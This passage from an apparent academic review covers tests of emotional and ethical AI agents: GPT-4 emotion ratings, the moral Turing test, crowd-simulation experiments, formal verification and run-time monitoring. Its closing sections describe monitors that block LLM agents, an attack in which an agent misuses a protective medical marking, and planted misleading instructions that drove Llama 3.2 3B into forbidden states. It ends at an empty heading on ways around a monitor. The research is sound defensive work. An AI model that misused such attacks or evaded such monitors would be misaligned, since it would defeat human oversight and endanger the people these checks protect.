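Observers can agree with one another about an emotion and still be wrong about what the person felt. Tak and Gratch (2024), in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective*, used 1,200 descriptions of real events, each rated by the person who had experienced the event and by five readers, and asked the language model GPT-4 for the same ratings. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The table shows results for two judgements that matter for moral emotions, with pleasantness for comparison.

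| Judgement | Person and average reader | Person and GPT-4 | Average reader and GPT-4 | Individual readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal standards | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Social norms | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Pleasantness | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

GPT-4 therefore seems more accurate when judged against the readers' answers than against the person's own. Tak and Gratch argue that the right standard depends on the purpose. A storytelling model should match how people in general perceive emotions, while a model for personal therapy should match what the individual feels. On this view, Battaglino and Damiano were right to ask an audience about Wallace, because he is a story character. Nearly half of their participants played video games at least three days a week, which also makes the group a suitable audience for a character in interactive stories. The same people's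 expectations would be much weaker evidence of how a crowd feels in a real evacuation.

The average answer can also hide real differences between people. For *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), 72 Americans imagined themselves in everyday emotional situations and rated each one on 17 scales, such as how pleasant it was. Even averages of nearly four ratings per situation had a reliability of only 0.44 out of 1. But individuals differed in consistent ways across situations, so carelessness does not explain all of the disagreement. The eight language models in the study represented each emotion more uniformly than people did and separated emotions more sharply. This uniformity may not matter for a single character, but a simulated crowd could match the average person and still have too little variety.

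Disagreement between people also limits how well any model can score. In Wallace's story, no single answer could have matched more than 69 per cent of participants, and the model reached that limit by giving the most popular answer. Two participants picked at random would have chosen the same action only 57 per cent of the time. A tester should report how often people agree with one another alongside how often they agree with the model.

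### When the model becomes the answer key

Agreement with people doesn't make an agent's answer correct. Almost all participants had Mark take the job in New York and let his wife and baby leave for Italy without him, but they were saying what a man with Mark's values would do, not whether he should do it.

Using the model to mark people's answers raises a different problem. In *Modeling Emotion Understanding in Stories*, Ceccaldi, Battaglino and colleagues gave the same three stories to 13 people with traumatic brain injury and 11 healthy people. They awarded points for choosing the model's action and emotions, and counted departures from its emotions as errors. On average, the healthy participants matched the model's action in 2.00 of the three stories and the patients in 2.15. The healthy group's rate of 67 per cent is lower than the original study's 81 per cent, but the group is too small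 to show that the difference is real.

Ceccaldi and colleagues expected the patients to have more difficulty with moral emotions, but the patients scored higher on them than the healthy group (2.15 against 1.36), although the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the patients' tendency to select too many emotions, which would also produce more matches by chance. They still regard the experiment as indirect validation of the model. This support is weak, because the scores did not show the predicted impairment and the researchers scored the answers on the assumption that the model was correct.

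The scoring also repeated a known fault in the model. Three patients and one healthy participant chose pride for Wallace, which did not match the model's answer, although Battaglino and Damiano had already accepted pride as a reasonable response. The researchers hope to use virtual characters to help patients practise understanding moral emotions. Unless they correct the answer key, they could teach patients that someone in Wallace's position should not feel proud of staying honest.

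## Whether observers can recognise a moral motive from behaviour

People who read Wallace's story knew how he ranked his values before they said what he would feel, but viewers of a simulated crowd have to guess motives from movement. They might see one figure stop beside an injured one while another runs past. Designers of films and games want viewers to guess correctly, because members of a crowd rarely explain their actions. It is less clear what a correct guess proves about the agents.

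### The moral Turing test and its critics

In 1950, Alan Turing described an imitation game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000, in which the interrogators may talk only about morality. The machine passes if they can't identify it more often than they would by guessing. The test doesn't require a definition of morality, so people who disagree about ethics can still agree on whether a machine has passed.

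Headleand considered this test for simulated crowds and rejected it. It requires fluent conversation, which most simulated agents lack. The judge must choose between two candidates and can't record that both were equally convincing. The test also needs a person to compare the machine with, and researchers can't put volunteers in a real fire. Failing proves little, because people fail such tests too. In the 2008 BotPrize, where judges rated their opponents in a shooting game for humanness, only one of the five human players reached the pass mark of 80 per cent.

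Asking judges to choose between two options can also hide what they notice. In a study of the video game Pong that Headleand cites, judges said which of two players acted more like a human. One judge was right 14 times out of 16 and another was wrong 14 times out of 16. A judge who guessed would do that badly in only about one in 480 sets of 16 choices, so the second judge probably saw the difference but misread it. Their combined score is 50 per cent, the same as would be expected if neither could tell the players apart.

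The need for language is easier to overcome. In the experiments for *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, participants had to work out from behaviour, rather than conversation, when a human was controlling Sony's robot dog AIBO.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that such a test is insufficient for evaluating an autonomous system. A machine that only has to resemble people can pass by deceiving its judges, and may have to copy human failings to pass. They argue that designers should instead make the system transparent, with an explicit representation of how it bases its decisions on norms, so that others can verify its behaviour. *The “big red button” is too late* describes a safeguard that tests a system's decisions in simulated scenarios before it acts in the real world. This doesn't require explicit norms, but the paper describes it as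 less ideal than verification.

In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults moral judgements written by people and by GPT-4. Participants who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. When then asked which judgements came from the machine, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore failed the original moral Turing test, possibly because its answers seemed too good.

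A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the high ratings of GPT-4's answers to writing style. The experiment used only ten pairs of answers, and the human answers came from undergraduates. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its ratings are now mainly of historical interest, but it is still unclear what judges respond to. The moral Turing test still has defenders, including Bohn in *The Moral Turing Test*.

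Headleand changed the question put to observers because a film may need a coward or a villain, and a test that passes only good behaviour would fail such a character even when it behaves as its designer wanted. Observers instead watch a video and say which of several motives the agents seem to have. In a second stage, they rate how believable the behaviour is. The method needs neither conversation nor a human performance for comparison.

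### How the Trilogy crowd decides whom to help

The agents are simple figures in a square hall with obstacles and narrow exits. Something dangerous, such as an explosion, happens in the hall and everyone tries to leave. Occasionally an agent is injured, turns red, slows to a fifth of its normal speed and calls for help. It recovers if another agent touches it.

Trilogy, the architecture that controls the agents, has three layers: sense, think and act. The think layer has separate parts for emotion, reasoning and basic drives. The program first sets the levels of three simulated brain chemicals. Serotonin rises as the agent gets closer to the centre of its group, dopamine as it approaches an exit, and adrenaline as it approaches the danger. Each level is 1 minus the ratio of the relevant distance to the agent's range of vision, with a minimum of 0. An agent that can see 30 metres and stands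 6 metres from the danger has an adrenaline level of 1 − 6 ÷ 30 = 0.8.

These three levels define a point in a three-dimensional space that also contains eight emotions, and the agent takes on the nearest one. The emotion then changes the weights of three ethics modules at every time step. The table shows the changes for four of the emotions.

| Emotion | Altruism | Egoism | Utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
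| Joy | +0.03 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| Shame | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Fear | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Distress | −0.02 | +0.05 | −0.01 |

The egoist module strengthens the drives towards exits and away from danger. The altruist module sends the agent towards anyone injured. It also weakens the agent's drive to escape if the agents around it are doing badly. The utilitarian module makes the agent help only if the group around it is doing badly and the agent itself is doing well. The act layer then combines all the drives into one direction of movement.

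Shame in this design depends on where the agent is standing. The agent never judges its actions against a value, so its shame is not a moral emotion in the sense that applies to Max. An agent that runs past an injured neighbour and reaches the exit with its group, far from the danger, will probably feel joy.

Headleand created each type of crowd by giving one module a weight of 0.7 and the other two 0.15 each. With emotions switched on, these labels may become inaccurate. An altruist that stays in distress gains 0.05 of egoism and loses 0.02 of altruism at each step. Unless the program limits the change, egoism overtakes altruism after eight steps, at 0.55 against 0.54. A video labelled "altruists" could therefore show agents whose strongest motive at that moment is egoism, and an observer who correctly called them egoists would be marked wrong.

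### Tuning by eye

Before showing the crowd to anyone, Headleand ran 129 simulations with 40 agents and adjusted the parameters until the behaviour looked as expected. Headleand then compared the simulated behaviour with news footage of attacks, protests and stampedes. Headleand had identified several kinds of event in this footage, including bystanders who notice someone in distress and do nothing, people who start to help but turn back, and the rare person who moves closer to danger to rescue somebody.

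The crowd is partly based on real footage, but the motives are the designer's interpretation. Headleand classes bystanders as egoists and rescuers as altruists, while acknowledging that intention is difficult to determine from action. Nobody asked the people in the videos why they acted as they did, and a man who runs past an injured stranger, for example, may be looking for his daughter.

Some simulated behaviour that looks moral is also a by-product of movement rules. At a crowded exit, altruists sometimes stand against the wall and let others through, partly because their module strengthens the drive to keep away from other agents. Headleand chose this setting after some experimentation because it helped altruists get out of the way. An agent that avoided others for non-moral reasons might behave the same way.

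In one of the egoist runs, an agent turned towards an injured neighbour, moved very slowly for a while and then continued to the exit. The program had only blended a direction towards the neighbour with one towards the exit, and the two partly cancelled out, but the agent looked as if it had thought about helping and decided against it.

### Naming the motive

Headleand then ran two online experiments. Participants read a short definition of each motive, watched one video of each crowd and ranked the motives from most to least likely. In the first experiment, 51 people saw egoists, altruists and utilitarians, each with and without the emotion layer. In the second, 78 people saw the three crowds and an unmotivated control with the emotions and ethics modules switched off. The table shows how often participants put the intended motive first.

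| Crowd | First experiment, no emotions | First experiment, emotions | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 72.5% | 76.5% | 61.5% |
| Altruist | 66.7% | 56.9% | 56.4% |
| Utilitarian | 54.9% | 64.7% | 57.7% |
| Unmotivated | – | – | 61.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 25% |

All these results are clearly better than guessing. Emotions made almost no difference overall, with 99 correct answers out of 153 without them and 101 with them. The fall for altruists and the rise for utilitarians are both small enough to be due to chance, although the fall would also be expected if distress was turning altruists into egoists.

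However, random guessing among all the options is too low a baseline. Altruists and utilitarians help the injured, while egoists and unmotivated agents mostly look after themselves. An observer who noticed only whether anyone was helping, and guessed at random between the two motives that fitted, would get half the answers right in the second experiment.

Participants' first choice came from the correct pair of motives in 91 per cent of cases. In those cases, they picked the correct motive 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. In the first experiment, participants who watched an altruist or a utilitarian crowd and named one of those two motives were also right 65 per cent of the time, both with and without emotions. Observers therefore recognised helping very reliably, but identified the reason for it much less reliably.

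The design of the modules may explain some of the confusion. In Headleand's description, altruists suppress their own drive to reach an exit, but utilitarians do not. However, the published settings reduce that drive by 1.5 in both modules, so the crowds may have looked more alike than intended. The definitions also overlap. One participant labelled an egoist crowd utilitarian because leaving the injured behind made it easier for everyone else to escape.

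The other common mistake was confusing egoists with the unmotivated control agents. In the second experiment, 26 of the 78 participants thought the egoists were unmotivated, and 20 thought the unmotivated agents were egoists. Headleand suggests that the two behaviours look similar and that some people refuse to call self-interest ethical. One participant wrote that the agent "just looks out for itself, which isn't ethical".

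Headleand thinks the disagreement is largely about the meaning of the word, because participants rated the egoists as the most believable crowd and the control as the least. These ratings show that the two crowds looked different, but participants may have thought only that one moved more naturally, without seeing a motive in it. The control agents also kept their basic drives, which by default pull them towards exits and away from danger, so they were already pursuing their own interests even without an "egoism" module to strengthen those drives.

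The small number of videos is a further weakness. Headleand recorded three for each crowd, and each participant saw one of them at random. Using three protects against one odd recording better than a single video would, but the result for altruists still depends on three runs of the program, however many people watched them. A dramatic rescue in one video could account for many of the correct answers. Separate results for each video would help to rule this out.

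### Believability with and without emotions

The first experiment also tested whether emotions make the crowd more believable. Participants rated each video from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.4 with emotions and 2.9 without. This is an increase of about 17 per cent, but that percentage depends on where the scale starts. The numbers of participants in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

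| Crowd | Average, no emotions | Average, emotions | Rated emotions higher | Rated both equal | Rated emotions lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 3.24 | 3.78 | 28 | 14 | 9 |
| Altruist | 2.67 | 3.08 | 19 | 23 | 9 |
| Utilitarian | 2.90 | 3.45 | 31 | 10 | 10 |

If emotions made no difference, roughly equal numbers of people should have preferred each version. A split this uneven would then occur by chance less than 0.3 per cent of the time for egoists and utilitarians, but about 9 per cent of the time for altruists, so the improvement for altruists is less certain.

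Headleand also found no significant correlation between the two sets of ratings for any of the crowds. This doesn't show whether emotions helped, because a correlation only measures whether people who rated one video highly also rated the other highly. If everybody rated the version with emotions exactly one point higher, the ratings would be perfectly correlated despite the clear difference, whereas if everybody rated at random, there would be neither a correlation nor a difference.

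The improvement may be due to irregular movement rather than emotion itself. Participants described the agents without emotions as robotic, and one called their behaviour "too purposeful". One participant wrote of the agents with emotions that "they take time to make a decision". The emotion layer constantly changes the weights of the ethics modules, which makes the agents less predictable. Headleand could test this explanation with a third version in which the weights change at random by the same amounts. If viewers found that crowd just as believable, they would be responding to the irregular movement, much as readers may have responded to GPT-4's style.

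Believability ratings also reflect what viewers expect of people. Altruism received the lowest ratings of the three motives in both experiments, and one participant found the altruists unrealistic because "they didn't protect themselves". This comment criticises altruistic behaviour in an emergency rather than the program's simulation of it.

### What the unmotivated control can establish

In the second experiment, the control received by far the lowest ratings. In the published table, the column for ratings of 5 mistakenly repeats the column for ratings of 4, but readers can calculate the correct figures from the totals and the number of participants.

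| Crowd | Ratings of 5 | Average rating | Participants who rated it above the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | 19 | 3.94 | 74 of 78 |
| Utilitarian | 4 | 3.62 | 70 of 78 |
| Altruist | 4 | 3.09 | 61 of 78 |
| Unmotivated | 0 | 1.87 | – |

The last column is strong evidence that participants found the motivated crowds more believable. Headleand again tests the difference with correlations, which can't establish it. A Jarque-Bera test on the ratings gave a p-value of 0.0323, which is evidence against a normal distribution, but Headleand concludes from it that the ratings are normally distributed. Neither mistake affects the comparison with the control, because counting how many participants preferred each crowd doesn't require a normal distribution.

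Participants also ranked the four crowds, and the overall order was the same. However, thirteen people ranked the egoists last, and therefore below the control, even though all but four participants had rated the egoists above the control a few minutes earlier. At least nine people must have contradicted their own ratings, perhaps because they entered the ranking in reverse order.

The control did badly, but it lacked both emotions and ethics modules, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference to viewers. Removing only the ethics modules wouldn't answer this, because emotions in Trilogy act only through those modules and the crowd would move exactly like the control. It would be more useful to show the same people the control, the full version and a crowd with ethics modules but no emotions.

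The first experiment, which had different participants from the second, included crowds with ethics modules but no emotions. These crowds received an average rating of 2.9, compared with 1.9 for the control in the second experiment and about 3.5 for crowds with both components. This suggests that the ethics modules contributed more than the emotions did. The comparison is rough, because people judge a video partly against the others they have seen. For example, one participant gave a crowd 3 because it was "a little better" than the last one.

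Tuning may also explain the control's low rating. Headleand describes adjusting the three motivated crowds until they looked right, but does not mention adjusting the control. The low rating surprised Headleand because the control is similar to a standard flocking model, which viewers usually find believable. Tuning the control as carefully as the other crowds would have made the comparison fairer.

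### Testing motives in a different setting

The experiments used the same kind of hall, danger and injuries that the designer had used to tune the visible signs of each motive, with different starting positions. Viewers recognised the motives, so the signs communicate what the designer meant in that setting. The experiments don't show that the altruist module would produce recognisable altruism on a sinking ship with too few lifeboats. To test that, Headleand would have to put the agents on the ship without changing their settings and ask new observers to name the motives.

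Observers would also learn more from contrast pairs than from single videos. The altruist and utilitarian modules differ most clearly when the helper is itself in trouble, because an altruist still goes to the injured agent while a utilitarian stops helping. Observers could watch the same rescue twice, once with the helper safe and once with the helper close to the danger. If they then told the two motives apart much more often than 65 per cent of the time, the earlier confusion would have come from the choice of scenes.

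Even perfect scores would not show why an agent acted, because one that rescued the injured only to earn a reward could produce identical videos. To tell such an agent from an altruistic one, a tester would have to look inside the program, as Arnold and Scheutz recommend.

### When a convincing appearance is enough

Headleand accepts most of this limitation but argues that it doesn't matter for films and games. Their designers depend on an audience willing to believe in an illusion, so they need to measure the audience's subjective judgement. A crowd is convincing enough if viewers see it as selfish or brave. Headleand restricts the conclusions to creative uses and warns against assuming that the models suit other kinds of ethical simulation.

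This reply is convincing for a film, because the director sees every shot before the audience does and can replace any that looks wrong. A game designer can't watch every situation in advance, because players may block an exit or lead the danger towards the injured. The agents' behaviour in those situations depends on the mechanism behind it. For example, agents that let others pass because they like to keep their distance will also stand aside when nobody wants to get through, and players may notice.

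A believable appearance isn't enough when someone uses the crowd to predict what people will do. A safety engineer who wants to know how quickly a hall will empty needs to know how many people stop to help and for how long, and believability ratings don't measure either. Tuning the crowd to raise those ratings could make the prediction worse. Viewers found egoists the most believable and altruists the least, so the tuning would produce a selfish crowd regardless of how often real people help each other.

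## Checking stated properties by proof and by run-time monitoring

A tester who can look inside the program has two ways to check a stated property. Suppose the designers require Max to feel ashamed whenever he steals. The tester can try to prove, before anyone uses the program, that no possible run breaks this requirement, or can have a second program monitor each step of a run as it happens. A proof covers situations that nobody thought of testing, but it holds only within a model. Monitoring checks what actually happens in the monitored runs and no others.

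### Searching every possible run

Model checking is an automatic search through all the states a program can reach. The checker starts from an initial state, such as one where Max is hungry, Mary is in the room and the drawer is shut. It works out every state that could come next, for example if Mary leaves or Max opens the drawer, and does the same from each of those. If it finds a run that breaks the stated property, it outputs the steps that led there. If it runs out of new states first, the property holds for the whole model.

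This search can succeed even when there are too many paths to test. Winikoff and Cranefield counted trillions of paths through one BDI program, but many paths lead to the same state, and the checker explores each state only once. The number of states must be finite, however, and each state must include any morally relevant history. If the state doesn't record that Mary has already refused Max, the checker can't distinguish stealing after a refusal from stealing straight away.

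*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes AJPF, a checker for BDI agents that examines the code the agent will run. Many other checkers examine a handwritten model, which may differ from the program. AJPF does its checking in advance, so it doesn't slow the agent down. The properties it checks can refer to the agent's beliefs, for instance that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination. Developers could also translate the properties into ordinary language, so that people without a mathematical background can compare them with what they wanted.

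### Proving that an aircraft picks the least bad plan

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used AJPF on an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent normally follows the rules of the air. When none of its usual plans works, it gets alternatives from a planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Higher-ranked concerns are more serious to violate. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious, and compares the remaining violations if there is a tie.

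In the scenario the researchers verified, another aircraft approaches head-on and does not give way. The rules require a right turn, but this fails, and three plans remain.

| Plan | Concerns at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Turn-right rule (2) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Emergency landing | Low-flying rule (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |

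The checker let the other aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so that any plan could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, one for each concern. Together, the properties mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every other untried plan violates one that is at least as serious. Each proof covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

The four properties do not rule out every faulty agent. Suppose an agent tries an emergency landing before returning to base. It takes on two extra risks for no benefit, but returning to base also risks a collision with an aircraft, the most serious concern. Every untried plan is therefore "at least as bad" by the stated standard, and the faulty agent passes all four checks. The researchers mention that further properties of the same kind could establish that the agent always picks the best option. A successful proof is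 only as informative as the property it proves, so it is useful to ask which faulty programs would also pass, as one would with a test scenario.

### EthicAA's rules and tokens

In *Ethics and autonomous agents*, Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017) describe how the French project EthicAA approached the same problem. They consider model checking difficult or even infeasible for very complex systems, and prefer theorem proving, in which a program derives a property by logical steps without listing the system's states. Their framework, GDT4MAS, describes an agent as a tree of goals. To light a room, for example, an agent first walks in, because a sensor should turn on the light, and uses the switch if that fails. GDT4MAS generates many small claims from this description and passes them to an automatic prover. No prover can settle every claim in this kind of logic, so a failed proof doesn't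 always mean that the agent is faulty.

GDT4MAS mainly proves invariants, statements that stay true throughout a run, so the project had to express morality as invariants. A moral rule specifies what the agent may do in given circumstances, and an ethical rule ranks the moral rules when they conflict. *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems* (Mermet) and *Formal verification of moral values in MAS* (Bonnet, Mermet and Simon) both present this approach. So far the project has worked out how to translate two moral rules at a time into invariants.

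In one example, an agent has to tell two others, A and B, why a meeting date doesn't suit it. It has four possible answers. The first is true but would hurt A. The third would also hurt A, and the fourth would hurt B. One moral rule demands the truth, and a second forbids hurting anyone. If the second rule ranks higher, the invariant requires the agent to tell B the truth and give A the second or fourth answer. A successful proof would show that the agent always does this. But the invariant applies to each listener separately, so it allows the agent to give A the fourth answer, which would hurt B, and A may well repeat it.

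For other dilemmas, the project used Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens mark the conditions that currently hold and events move or remove those tokens. Boissier and colleagues represented each moral value as a token, and a decision that betrays the value uses up its token. They simulated these nets one decision at a time, so the results illustrate outcomes but don't prove anything about all possible runs. Petri nets can also support verification, and *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) uses them to verify ethical decisions under risk.

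The simulation results depend on where the designer attaches each value. If the agent pushes a man in front of the trolley to save five people, it uses up the token for "Thou shalt not kill". If it diverts the trolley and kills one person, no token disappears, because the net attaches the value to the decision and not to the resulting death. Boissier and colleagues point out that somebody who judges actions by their consequences would attach the value differently. In another net, an agent monitors a patient with diabetes who has eaten sweets. Telling the doctor is the only option that betrays no value, but this is because the rule against lying does not cover withholding information from the patient.

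### The modelled world and the stated ethics

Even a complete search covers only the world in the model. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) checked a robot that tries to stop two people from walking into a hole. Before each move, part of its program simulates the available actions and keeps those that are safest for the people. Since the checker needs a finite number of states, the researchers replaced the physical room with a grid of 25 squares.

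They proved that the robot always reaches its destination. They could not prove that nobody falls into the hole, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the person. On the grid, one person never fell and the other fell in 71.8 per cent of cases. In earlier experiments with physical robots playing all the parts, the rescuer saved at least one of the two in only about 58 per cent of runs. The proof was sound for the grid, but it would have been far too optimistic as a prediction for the physical robots.

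Dennis and colleagues then removed the grid and checked the decision rule alone. They gave it four abstract actions, each with any combination of four bad outcomes, making 16⁴ = 65,536 cases. They proved that if the rule selects an action that puts a person in the hole, every alternative does so too. The proof doesn't depend on the layout of a room, but it assumes that the robot predicts the outcomes correctly. Their later work on the aircraft, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), attaches the same condition to its claim that the agent picks the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) adds that the design assumes the agent's ordinary behaviour is ethical by default.

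A proof does not check whether the stated ethics are right either. In another of the aircraft scenarios, the brakes fail on the runway. The text ranks damage to the aircraft as the least serious concern and a collision with a manned aircraft as the most serious, but the published code reverses these ranks. An agent that used the ranks in the code would keep going towards the manned aircraft, and would still pass a proof that it always chooses the best plan according to its ranks. Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the version they ran was presumably correct.

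Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, distinguish proving that a program applies its ethical rules correctly from proving that the rules give the right answer in specific scenarios. They relate the first to verification and the second to validation. Their example is a smart home that should evacuate its residents in a fire. At night, it has to turn on the lights so that people can see the way out. The designers gave lighting a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and the residents' safety a value of +10. They also programmed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Because lighting counted as bad and was the means of escape, the house did not evacuate its residents.

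The program applied the principle as specified, so a proof of the first kind would have succeeded. Trying to prove that the house always evacuates in a fire exposes the mistake. An agent like Max, which adds everything up, would have scored the evacuation at +9 and carried it out. A veto would have left people in the burning house, although the lack of vetoes also lets Tom humiliate Pier for a post on a newspaper.

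### Why emotion intensities are hard to check

Ethical ranks are whole numbers, but emotion intensities can take any value in a range. The agent of Battaglino and colleagues has six emotions, not counting combined ones such as remorse. If each ran from 0 to 10 in whole steps, there would be 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, combinations. In steps of 0.1, there would be more than a trillion, before counting beliefs or goals. Emotions that fade can add even more states. Shame that falls by a tenth in every cycle goes from 7.0 to 6.3 to 5.67, and each value is a new state, so the search may go on indefinitely.

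A tester can reduce the number of states by grouping intensities into bands such as none, weak and strong. Six emotions then have only 3⁶ = 729 combinations. But Wallace's decision depends on whether refusing the key scores −7.65 or −6.8, and both would probably fall into the same band. The banded model would then either miss the change in his behaviour or allow both choices.

Theorem proving suits such cases better because it can treat an intensity as an unknown number. The earlier two-line argument that a higher priority for honesty never makes deception more likely is a proof of this kind, and it covers infinitely many priorities. It concerns only the formulas, so the tester still has to show that the program computes them correctly.

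### What a trace must record

Monitoring avoids the problem of too many states because a single run passes through only some of them. It depends on the trace, the time-ordered record of what the agent perceived, felt, considered and did. The table gives the entries for one cycle in which Max ranks honesty at 3, gives his goal of getting a sweet an importance of 8, and has a 50% chance of getting one if he asks.

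| Entry | Example | What it allows a tester to check |
|---|---|---|
| Percepts | There is a sweet on the table | Whether he noticed the relevant facts |
| Beliefs | The sweet belongs to Mary | Whether he knew that taking it was theft |
| Values at stake, with priorities | Honesty, 3 | Whether he still held the value |
| Appraisal results | Own action, blameworthy, caused by taking the sweet | Which action an emotion belongs to |
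| Emotion intensities | Shame, 3 | Whether the emotion occurred and how strong it was |
| Options considered | Steal: joy 8, shame 3, total 5. Ask: joy 4, total 4 | Whether he found both plans and scored them correctly |
| Chosen action | Takes the sweet | Whether he followed the scores |

The options contain the emotions Max anticipates, while the intensities describe the emotions he has after acting. The trace has to record the two separately, or a monitor could treat the shame Max expected as shame he felt.

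### Two properties and a short run

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a trace against stated properties while the agent runs. The designers might want Max to satisfy two properties:

- Whenever Max's action violates one of his own values, his shame is above zero in the next cycle.
- Whenever Max feels shame, he makes amends in that cycle or a later one.

Temporal logic expresses such statements compactly. G means "in every cycle", X means "in the next cycle", F means "in this cycle or a later one", and the arrow means "if … then".

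- G (violation → X (shame > 0))
- G (shame > 0 → F amends)

In the following invented run, shame starts at 3 and fades by 1.5 in each cycle.

| Cycle | What Max does | Violates his own value | Shame | Makes amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes one of Mary's sweets | Yes | 0 | No |
| 2 | Eats it | No | 3 | No |
| 3 | Apologises to Mary | No | 1.5 | Yes |
| 4 | Takes another sweet | Yes | 0 | No |
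| 5 | Tells Mary that he didn't take it | Yes | 0 | No |
| 6 | Goes home | No | 3 | No |

The monitor opens a case each time the "if" part of a property comes true. The theft in cycle 1 requires shame in cycle 2, and Max feels it, so that case is satisfied. The second theft requires shame in cycle 5, but Max feels none, so that case is violated. Shame could be missing under the 2013 rules if a single violation condition covered both thefts. The lie in cycle 5 violates honesty in a different way, and shame follows in cycle 6, so that case is satisfied.

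For the second property, the apology in cycle 3 satisfies the cases from cycles 2 and 3. The verdict for the shame in cycle 6 is undecided, because Max has not made amends but may still do so.

The verdict on a whole property differs from the verdicts on its cases. The first property is violated from cycle 5 onwards, whatever Max does later. Before cycle 5 it was undecided rather than satisfied, because "in every cycle" includes cycles that had not happened yet. The second property can never be violated while the run continues, because Max could still apologise later. If the designers want a verdict sooner, they have to set a deadline, such as requiring Max to make amends within three cycles.

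### Incomplete properties and false alarms

The first property detected the missing shame partly by luck. If shame had faded by 0.5 per cycle instead of 1.5, Max would still have had 1.5 left over from the first theft in cycle 5, and the monitor would have reported "satisfied" although the second theft caused no shame. A better property requires a new shame record caused by that specific action, so the trace needs the appraisal results as well as the intensities.

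The opposite error is a false alarm. Suppose Max takes Mary's sweet in the belief that it is his own. A monitor that uses the facts of the simulated world reports a violation because Max has committed a theft and feels no shame. The designers never intended him to be ashamed of something he doesn't know he has done, so the property should refer to what Max believes. A false alarm can also occur if the trace rounds a shame of 0.04 to 0.0.

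When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor's false-alarm rate is low. If one run in a thousand contains a real violation and the monitor wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, about 20 of every 21 alarms are false. The people checking them will soon stop looking carefully.

### Checking an action before it happens

A monitor can also stop an action instead of reporting it afterwards. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for simulated agents that use software tools to plan military operations. The main agent arranges medical evacuations. In one scenario, it obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, changes the cargo description to mention ammunition, and then sends the aircraft across. Each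 step is permissible on its own, but together they misuse the marking.

The system turns every action into an entry in a shared record. One monitor checks locations, such as where an aircraft may land or where a patient's record may be sent. Another checks the order and timing of events, and a third checks written text. When the agent proposes an action, the system applies it to a copy of the simulated world, runs the monitors and undoes it. The system carries out the action in the main simulation only if the monitors' combined verdict allows it.

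Besides "satisfied" and "violated", the monitors can return "presumably satisfied" and "presumably violated". "Presumably" means that a fallible method produced the verdict, in this case a search for suspicious words. "Undecided" in Max's run expresses a different kind of uncertainty, which doesn't arise in this system because all its rules concern the past or the present. Kekatos and colleagues note that a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" would need verdicts for both kinds of uncertainty. So would many rules for emotional agents, such as a rule that Max must eventually admit a lie, if a fallible program decides what counts as a lie.

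The researchers tested nine attacks and nine harmless runs.

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 0% |
| Any one monitor | 78% | 0% |
| Best pair of monitors | 33% | 0% |
| A rule that checks each action in isolation | 67% | 33% |
| All three, refusing only definite violations | 11% | 0% |
| All three, also refusing presumed violations | 0% | 0% |

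None of the nine attacks succeeded, but with so few attempts the true success rate could still be as high as about 30 per cent. The researchers therefore generated 400 randomised runs, in which the full system again made no errors. The rates of missed attacks and false alarms are therefore likely to be below about 2 per cent for scenarios of these kinds. However, the researchers designed the scenarios around their own rules, which they acknowledge favours the system.

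The random runs also exposed a fault that the hand-written ones had not. Two parts of the program looked up the same permission under different names, so the system refused all 33 harmless runs in which an agent had permission to open a communication channel. The hand-written attack for that rule involved no permission, so the mismatch did not affect its result.

In a small test, the researchers planted misleading instructions in the input to a language model, Llama 3.2 3B. The model reached a forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the system and in none of 12 with it. On harmless tasks, the system still blocked an average of 4.6 actions per run, although the model could then try another action.

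A larger test used a simple planner that did not know the rules about sharing records. Over 400 runs, it broke the rules 77 per cent of the time without the system and never with it. With the system, the proportion of records delivered fell from 100 to 85 per cent. The system refused something in 308 runs, of which 80.5 per cent still ended in a permitted delivery. Kekatos and colleagues attribute the 60 that did not to the lack of a permitted destination. They count 79 runs without a permitted destination, so 19 of these must have ended in a delivery anyway, perhaps because the records contained nothing confidential.

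### Ways around a monitor

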